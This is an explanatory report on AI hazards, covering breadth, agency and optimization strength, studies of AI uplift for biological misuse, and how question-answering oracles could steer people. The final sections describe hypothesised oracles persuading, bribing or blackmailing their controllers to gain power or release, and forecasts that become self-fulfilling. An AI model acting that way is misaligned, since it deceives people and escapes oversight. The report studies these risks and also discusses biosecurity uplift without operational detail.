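# The hazards of broad AI systems without goals and of narrow systems that optimize strongly

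## Breadth, agency and optimization strength

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do and, separately, in whether they act to bring about an outcome. A question-answering chatbot can explain a tax form, translate a poem and find the fault in a program, but it acts only when someone types and stops once it has replied. A video feed only chooses clips, but it does so for every viewer at all hours, picking each clip from a very large catalogue, recording how long the viewer watched, and picking again.

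People worry about the chatbot and the feed for different reasons. The usual fear about the chatbot is that it will help someone with bad intentions. The feed can cause harm even when no user intends any. Its operator chose a quantity such as minutes watched as a stand-in for what viewers want, and the system optimizes strongly for that quantity whether or not viewers get what they want.

The labels "general" and "narrow" capture only part of this difference, and the word "agent" helps little with the rest. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the word still has no standard definition. In defining it, OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Lassiter and Bent measure "agenticness" along five dimensions, which do not include breadth: interaction with an environment,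 learning, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and coherence over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), however, count breadth as one of four properties that make up agency in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Because the two surveys disagree about whether breadth is part of agency, it is safer to define breadth and agency separately.

### How the systems learn

Nearly all these systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve a score.

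For a language model, the first score measures prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 2 bits if *p* was one quarter and 1 bit if it was one half. Training adjusts the model's weights to shrink this penalty over an enormous body of text. That text contains arithmetic, law, gossip and code, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that predicting it well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general.

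In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring more total reward over time. Nobody has to show it the right action. Its actions also affect which situations it meets next, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be worth taking if it leads to more reward later. By contrast, when a system only predicts a fixed body of text, its guess about the next word does not change the word after it. Commercial chatbots are trained first on prediction and then by reinforcement from ratings of their answers, so "it only predicts text" is an incomplete description of them.

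### The axes

*Breadth*, or generality, is the range of tasks and domains in which a system performs competently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it from mastery of a single game to the full range of human cognitive tasks. *Capability* is how well a system does a given task. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but could do nothing else, so it had very high capability and almost no breadth. Breadth can also change while a system's other properties stay the same. For example, an answering model that covers only tax law and one that covers every subject may be equally accurate on tax and equally passive.

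Some measures of intelligence combine breadth and optimization strength. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these, the Legg-Hutter score, as a reference point. The score is a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. The paper notes that two systems with similar scores may have very different strengths.

*Agency* means choosing actions for their effect on some outcome, and adjusting them when circumstances change. It comes in degrees. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it was if the pipe were widened.

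In one worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. Suppose the odds on the cheese are then swapped and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials. If it switches to going left, it was going right *because of* the cheese. An observer can run this test by changing the consequences and watching what the mouse does, without access to its mind.

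*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as something developers decide, whatever the system is capable of. In the paper's main example, an agent is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Its model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work but stops to ask for preferences. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for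 feedback.

Usage of "agency" and "autonomy" also varies. Feng and colleagues tie agency partly to the reach of a system's tools, as does *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026). That paper also notes that whether a person must approve an action is a matter of autonomy, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent's inherent technical capability separately from the autonomy its operator allows, so a high capability rating informs how much autonomy to allow but doesn't determine it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes an older definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, under which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A thermostat that has run unattended for twenty years has no autonomy under this definition,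 but it has plenty by the standard that matters for oversight, which is whether a person must approve its actions.

*Optimization strength* is how far a process pushes a measure beyond the value that random or ordinary choice would give. Kenton and colleagues cite the researcher Alex Flint, who describes an optimizing system as one that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations. The smaller that set is relative to all possible outcomes, the stronger the optimization. There is no agreed unit, but a simple option is to measure strength in bits as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of ordinary choices that would have scored at least as well. For a feed, picking the top-scoring clip out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, and picking the top one out of a million takes about 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average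 and the best of a million about 4.9.

The feed's breadth, agency and autonomy are the same in both cases, because it is still only sorting a list. An assistant told to book any flight under $400 may show agency by searching several sites and trying again when a seat sells out, but it hardly optimizes, because it accepts the first fare that qualifies. The timing of optimization also matters. Training may have strongly optimized a network's weights for accurate output even though the finished network doesn't search for anything when it runs.

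### The grid and its hard cases

Setting breadth against agency gives four boxes. Capability, autonomy and optimization strength can vary inside each of them.

| | Little or no agency | Substantial agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Protein-structure predictor; route planner; thermostat (borderline) | Chess engine during a game; video feed together with its retraining |
| **Broad** | Language model that only answers (disputed) | The same model running a task by itself |

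A protein-structure predictor such as DeepMind's AlphaFold is the easiest system to classify. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than people can, but its output does not depend on what anyone will do with the shape, so it clearly fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency.

A chess engine has agency in a narrow domain, because it picks each move for its effect on the result and responds to whatever the opponent does. Two engines of equal playing strength could still differ in their agency, depending on how they are built. An engine that searches ahead uses a model of what each move leads to, so its choices change if someone changes the rules in that model. An engine that plays directly from a frozen network, without search, would keep choosing moves as before.

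In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to illustrate what he called tool AI, a system that computes and displays options and leaves the acting to a person. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, in which he says that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky reclassified such systems as planning oracles. An oracle is a system that affects the world only through its answers. A route planner does optimize quite strongly over the possible routes, but it stays out of the right-hand column of the grid because a driver carries out the plan. If the same software were connected to a steering wheel, it would move into that column with its breadth unchanged and most of its code untouched.

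A thermostat shows why agency needs degrees. It senses the temperature and switches the heater on when the room cools, without anyone approving each switch. But if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. They also conclude that a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. Similarly, a video feed's ranking formula may only sort videos on a given afternoon, but the operator keeps retraining it on what viewers did, so the formula and operator together adapt.

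The two entries in the bottom row may have identical weights. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) attributes the difference between them to a closed loop in which the system perceives, tracks its state, decides, acts, and uses the result to choose what to do next. A single call to a model has no such loop. Software around the model adds one, along with tools such as a browser or a command line.

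In something close to a before-and-after comparison, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Goal complexity is how far the goal breaks down into subgoals that need balancing. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
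|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Between the chat-only model and the one with tools, generality stays at 3 and every other rating rises by one. Tools may not explain the whole difference, because the two models come from different companies and Claude 3.5 also reasoned better. Both models are also old now. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the profile of one underlying model may vary greatly with its tools and surroundings. The ratings therefore apply to the deployed system and can't be determined from the model's name alone.

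They also rate ChatGPT-3.5, which could take no action online, higher on efficacy than AlphaGo, because people read its answers and act on them. Genewein and colleagues use this fact to make a stronger claim, that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is already an agent, whose actions are text and whose control over events is weak. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had already described a similar case, a question-answering system whose answers bear on a market. Anyone who knows the answer will factor it into their trades, so the answer changes the world it describes.

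That argument establishes influence, but agency, as defined here, also requires the system to pick its answers *for* their influence. Whether training produces that tendency is a separate question about the incentives of oracles. Frozen weights are also weaker evidence against agency than they seem. If someone reverses the heater, a thermostat has no way of learning this, but a language model can read it in the prompt and may well advise a different setting. So the answering model belongs in the "little agency" column, though it has some agency, and how much depends on how its developer trained it. Genewein and colleagues accept that very high cognitive ability could in theory come without agency, but they expect economic pressure to favor systems that need less supervision.

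### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre uses different axes. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), the long-standing aim of building machines that match people across nearly all cognitive work, as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his account, only humans had all three to a high degree, while the systems of early 2025 typically had one or two. They were capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous within a small domain.

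Aguirre uses "generality" to mean breadth and "intelligence" to mean roughly capability. His "autonomy" covers more than acting without approval. The abilities it requires include planning, agency and self-direction, so his scheme puts agency and autonomy on one axis. It has no separate axis for optimization strength. His "Tool AI" is also broader than Karnofsky's because it includes competent agents that remain narrow and controllable. Aguirre argues that the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence carries a danger of its own, but his use of "autonomy" for both agency and acting without approval matters when weighing that argument.

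### Hazard profiles

A system's place on these axes suggests how it is likely to do harm. The answers to five questions determine its *hazard profile*, the typical way it causes harm. A self-driving car, which is narrow, agentic and highly autonomous, illustrates how the questions work.

1. Who supplies the harmful aim? It may be a user, the operator who chose the measure, the system itself or nobody. For the car it is usually nobody, since a crash is an accident.
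2. What does the system contribute? It might be knowledge, speed, relentless selection or the action itself. The car does the driving.
3. By what route does the harm arrive? The car acts on the physical world directly. A chatbot's answer has to pass through a person who believes it or uses it.
4. What bounds the harm? One car can injure only the people near it, and it can do nothing but drive. A fault common to a whole fleet would loosen that bound.
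5. How would anyone notice? A crash is obvious within seconds, and it leaves a wreck and a police report. A harm that makes millions of people slightly worse off leaves nothing of the kind, and finding it may take a controlled experiment.

The first question follows a common way of sorting AI risks. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide them by who or what is responsible: misuse, where a person intends the harm; misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers did not want; and systemic risk, where many actors and systems together cause harm that no one intended. They grade severity separately, from local harms, through catastrophes that affect around a tenth of humanity, to irreversible losses. They acknowledge that their categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. A feed that maximizes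 watch time, for example, involves both a badly chosen target and a society of viewers, advertisers and video makers who adapt to it. The profile has four more questions because knowing who or what is responsible does not show how far such a harm can spread or whether anyone would notice it.

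## How a broad system without goals adds to what a malicious user can do

When someone uses a question-answering model to plan a crime, the user has the goal and the model provides missing knowledge, such as a fact, the order of steps, or why the last attempt failed. The user acts on the answer and then asks another question. This can happen with fraud or hacking, but much of the careful measurement concerns biology, where the harm from one successful attempt could spread far beyond the person responsible.

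### Uplift and the number of people who use it

*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the best other help available. A chatbot that repeats a textbook provides little uplift to someone who could have found the same passage with a search engine. A fair test therefore compares people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet.

The harm that uplift adds depends on how many people are willing and able to use it. Suppose *N* people attempt something harmful, each with a chance of success *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it. The model then adds *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) successes on average, and multiplying by the damage from each success gives the added harm. If 200 people try, raising their chances from 1% to 1.4% adds 0.8 successes, while raising them from 40% to 56% adds 32. Both are a 1.4-fold uplift, so a ratio is of little use for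 judging danger without the starting chance of success.

*N* can also change. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, points out that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat look achievable, more people may attempt it, raising the odds that one succeeds. He also thinks very few people want to cause mass death. The motive for a crime like fraud is common, so even a small uplift could add up to a lot of harm.

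Sandbrink's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, yet one explanation for the failure is that he misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was using. A chatbot could have corrected this in one reply. On another project, he had the relevant written protocols but still couldn't make the procedure work. There he would have needed something more like a patient laboratory assistant, who could hear what happened and suggest what to change. The cult had other problems too, so better advice might not have been enough.

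### Why breadth matters

A complicated plan fails if any one of its steps fails. Suppose a plan has five independent steps and a novice has an even chance of completing each. The novice's chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A narrow aid that raises the chance of success at one step to 90% raises that overall chance to just under 6%, while a broad aid that does the same for every step raises it to 59%.

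The same arithmetic limits how much a broad system can help. Suppose the novice has only a 1% chance of completing one of the steps, and the system can't improve it. Raising the chance at each of the other four from 50% to 90% increases the overall chance about tenfold, from 0.06% to 0.66%. The plan still fails more than 99% of the time. Much of the dispute about AI and biological weapons is over whether such a step exists and, if so, whether better advice can get a novice past it.

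A real plan also requires different kinds of knowledge at different steps. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had one panel of experts grade the science in hypothetical attack plans and another grade the operational side, including the chance that the authorities would step in. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In the chemical scenario, access to a language model somewhat improved the operational side of plans that people had already drafted, but not the science. A tool limited to chemistry could not have given that help.

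A broad system can also answer questions from several disciplines, so a malicious user has less need to recruit specialists, any of whom might refuse or go to the police. Sandbrink notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programs, and probably terrorist groups as well.

### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink distinguishes language models from biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. People can misuse either kind of system even if it has no goals of its own. He expects language models to lower the *barrier* to misuse for many people by making existing knowledge easier to use. Design tools are most useful to people who are already skilled, and may raise the *ceiling*, the worst harm that anyone could cause.

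| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Only a few actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
| **With design tools** | A skilled few can cause worse harm than before | More people can cause that worse harm |

The argument for a higher ceiling of harm rests partly on a trade-off that some biologists have hypothesized in natural pathogens, between how easily they spread and how sick they make people. Sandbrink worries that deliberate design might escape this trade-off. He also suggests that governments might find biological weapons more attractive if design tools made the effects more predictable. He called many of these risks speculative in 2023, when design tools could produce only proteins with relatively simple, single functions.

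Design tools have since improved. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe an experiment in which models trained on DNA generated whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them were viable. They add that no published study has yet shown an AI-designed new human pathogen working in the laboratory. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) disputes how new the bacteriophages were, comparing the work to tuning a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of one ballad, and then asking for a long poem with that ballad's plot and opening line. So far, there is more evidence that AI can rewrite known viruses than that it can design more harmful ones.

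Language models may come to raise the ceiling of harm as well as lower the barrier to misuse. Sandbrink expected that they might let people operate design tools in plain English, or even become better than those tools at design. There are early signs of this. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, independently designed new proteins that bound to their targets when researchers tested them.

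A malicious user can also misuse a narrow tool without help from a broad one. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues took a generative model that a drug-discovery team would use to find safe medicines and reversed its scoring, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, both known and new, according to Chan and colleagues. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* gives the figure as 40,000 molecules in six hours. The software optimized strongly for a score that people had defined, but it could not hold a conversation and did not act on the results.

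Misuse requires only a capability that someone can redirect. A malicious user of a chatbot supplies the aim in a question, and here the researchers supplied it in the scoring rule. The narrow tool didn't help with the steps that follow a list of molecules, such as working out which candidates are real and making one. Its users would have needed that expertise already, which limits how many people could exploit it. Access is less of a limit. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

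### Novices at the bench and at the keyboard

Early studies found little uplift. Chan and colleagues summarize two of them. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 brought at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain over the internet, and an exercise by the RAND research institute found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Both tested what people could write down. In February 2026, two teams published studies in which novices worked through tasks at length, one in a laboratory and one on computers, with very different results.

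The nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, about 156 hours in all.

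Participants worked through five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Staff taught them safety and told them the objectives but gave them no protocols. They had to work out which supplies to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

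On the trial's main measure, completing the three core tasks, four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio between those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the results are consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

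Partial progress shows the models' effect more clearly. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest loss or a large gain. The estimated probability of some gain was 85.5%. They ran this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

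In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems to work on entirely on a computer. The problems came from eight sets of difficult biology questions and design tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with models and working without them. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each worked either with models or without them.

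Accuracy rose from about 5% among the controls to over 17% among novices with models, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes these novices as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The novices with models did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets and beat experts on three of the four for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

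| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| **Setting** | Laboratory, eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours for one task |
| **Success with the internet alone** | 6.6% on the core sequence | About 5% of answers |
| **Success with models** | 5.2% on the core sequence | Over 17% of answers |
| **Main estimate of uplift** | 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task (0.74–2.62) | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (2.63–6.87) |

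### Why the two results differ

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. The studies used different tasks. In the computer-based one, a correct answer finishes the task, but in the laboratory someone still has to keep the cells free of contamination, notice when they look unhealthy, and do every later step properly. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to learn by watching it.

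How much a model adds also depends on what other help the user has. In the computer-based study, models brought a gain on every set except a long virology design task, where the controls scored 0.58 and the novices with models scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is weak evidence. It still fits the definition of uplift, because a model adds less when the user already has the right document.

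Both groups were held back by a lack of skill at elicitation, the researchers' term for getting good answers out of a model. In the laboratory, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. In the computer-based study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.49, experts 0.33 and assisted novices 0.25. Both studies therefore probably understate how much help a practiced user could get, but poor elicitation alone can't explain why one found so much more uplift than the other.

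A later analysis of the laboratory trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), points to another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any lab work. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many had asked for several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

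Of the 29 novices who had a sound plan, 12 succeeded (41%), which suggests that about two in five novices could do the hands-on part with such a plan. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know. But the models often gave wrong advice on a step that needed no manual skill, so the trial is weaker evidence that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle than the overall result of 12 successes out of 56 suggests.

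### From the models of mid-2025 to those of late 2026

All these participants used models that are now well over a year old. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Some of the findings do not depend on the models. The trial measured how well novices manage with only the internet, which experts had disagreed about, and that figure should change slowly. It also showed which tasks are hard. But it could not measure the error rate of a newer model, or the effect of the additional tools and habits that people build around a model in the months after its release.

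Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that current frontier models can guide a user accurately through a complete procedure for producing a live virus. These findings concern the quality of the advice and don't show how many novices could carry it out, but they make it likely that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift.

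Newer trials with human participants have mostly graded written plans. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the largest, in which 527 non-experts drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios using either a search engine or a pre-release model. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which tool had been used. The researchers counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing ones. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and the uplift fell below the threshold on retesting.

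Biology showed the least uplift of the four, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases. There may have been a smaller gain that the study did not count under its strict rule. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial from November, in which ten novices planned with a pre-launch version of a model called Beam and ten with a rival, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither model offers material uplift. That conclusion doesn't follow, because measuring uplift as defined here requires a group with only the internet, and both groups had a strong model. Such a trial can show whether one model is riskier than another already on the market.

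Tests of the models alone have given mixed results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which Reilly and colleagues had based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The score may slightly understate the agents' ability, since a different choice may sometimes have been just as sound, but it still suggests a weakness in the judgment that a stuck novice would most need from them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that existing benchmarks, built from images and charts chosen for publication, may miss the ambiguity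 of routine laboratory work.

### Was information ever the bottleneck?

Critics of this concern argue that the obstacle to making biological weapons has always been a lack of *tacit knowledge* rather than a lack of information. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people pick up through practice and rarely write down. Papers and protocols have been public for decades, yet trained scientists with money have failed to make these weapons. If the critics are right, a system that produces only text doesn't supply what malicious users lack.

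Sandbrink answers by distinguishing kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of a pipette, and a chatbot may convey little of it. "Weak" tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but usually don't, such as a small adjustment to a standard method. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining several fields. A good chatbot could supply a fair amount of weak and communal knowledge.

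In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, from basic manual techniques (days with supervision, weeks without) to diagnosing unfamiliar failures (years). They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, which US universities teach to well over 100,000 biology graduates a year.

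The laboratory trial supports parts of both positions. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep human cells alive, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But more than nine in ten failed to complete the core sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and every material. Someone acting alone would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the separate tasks into one project, and the trial tested none of this. University students learn with teachers beside them, so their numbers show that the skills can be taught, not that people can easily teach themselves.

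Falling costs strengthen the reply, because people can pay for steps they once had to do by hand. Chan and colleagues describe how DNA synthesis has moved from specialized facilities to commercial suppliers and increasingly to benchtop machines. They also cite experiments in which a language model wrote scripts that successfully ran a laboratory robot. When a customer can order a component or leave a procedure to a machine, more of the difficulty lies in knowing what to order, what to tell the machine and how to read the result. A language model can help with all of those, unless suppliers' checks or developers' filters get in the way. Tacit knowledge is therefore likely to be a weaker defense against future novices and models than it was against those of 2025. According to MIT Technology Review, many scientists still think that present precautions are enough.

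The focus on novices may also miss the people who stand to gain most. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university training may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and recognize a bad answer. Experts in neighboring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. These cases don't by themselves establish an intent to harm, but a trial that recruits only beginners provides little evidence about such users.

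The risk to the world does not rise in proportion to measured uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial before its results were known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with access to models to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure, and the virologists overestimated most.

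Respondents also estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Those who answered again after seeing the results gave a median of 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without. That fivefold uplift roughly doubled their estimate of the outbreak risk, to 0.7%. They expected 7% of the novices with models to succeed in an actual repeat in 2026.

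## How a system that only answers questions can still steer people

When someone misuses a chatbot, the harmful aim comes from that person. But a system that only answers questions can also change what people believe or do without anyone asking it to. Researchers worried about this well before modern chatbots existed.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) asked whether a superintelligent AI would be safe to use if it could only answer questions. They considered limiting the AI's actions in this way because ensuring that it had safe goals had proved harder than expected. After analyzing various methods of control, they concluded that such a system, called an oracle, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

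*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) restates the main worry, which is that an oracle confined to a box can still affect the world through its answers. A sufficiently capable one might get its controllers to give it more power by pretending to be benevolent, or by bribery or blackmail. It might also give answers that change the world in ways that lead to its release. The paper mentions informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and another its supervisor, and the oracle players got out surprisingly often. Those games show that people can persuade other people, but not that an AI system would try.

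The worry depends on the oracle having something to gain. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle gets its highest possible reward for escaping. Holden Karnofsky rejected that assumption. In a conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he argued that anyone who could design a computer to calculate the results of different actions could also design it to report those results instead of acting on them.

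He later put this more precisely, in a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes. An agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool is not instructed to raise that measure through the summary it shows the user. A route planner may misinterpret a request and put a bad route first, but it has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky is right about route planners. Whether other answering systems steer people depends on how developers select the answers. People often use "oracle manipulation" for three different mechanisms, none of which requires a wish to escape. A developer may score forecasts for accuracy after the public has reacted to them. A planner may rank plans by a criterion that omits something people care about, and leave the same thing out of its summary. Or a developer may train a system to give answers that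 people approve of.

### Forecasts scored after people have reacted

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability *q*, and its true probability is *p*. A common penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. The expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². If the forecast cannot affect *p*, this is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting its honest belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. An honest forecaster still has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), because the event is uncertain. This penalty is largest for a fair coin toss and shrinks toward zero as the event becomes nearly certain or impossible.

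Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.97. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.97 would therefore both be correct. Each is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that comes true because people heard it and reacted.

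Both forecasts are honest, but the second scores better. The expected squared error is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 for the first and 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029 for the second. The logarithmic penalty used to train language models gives the same order, with about 0.47 bits for the first and 0.19 for the second. Any process that selects forecasts for their accuracy after publication will therefore favor the one that causes the run. This happens even if nobody wants the bank to fail, because a bank that will almost certainly fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive.

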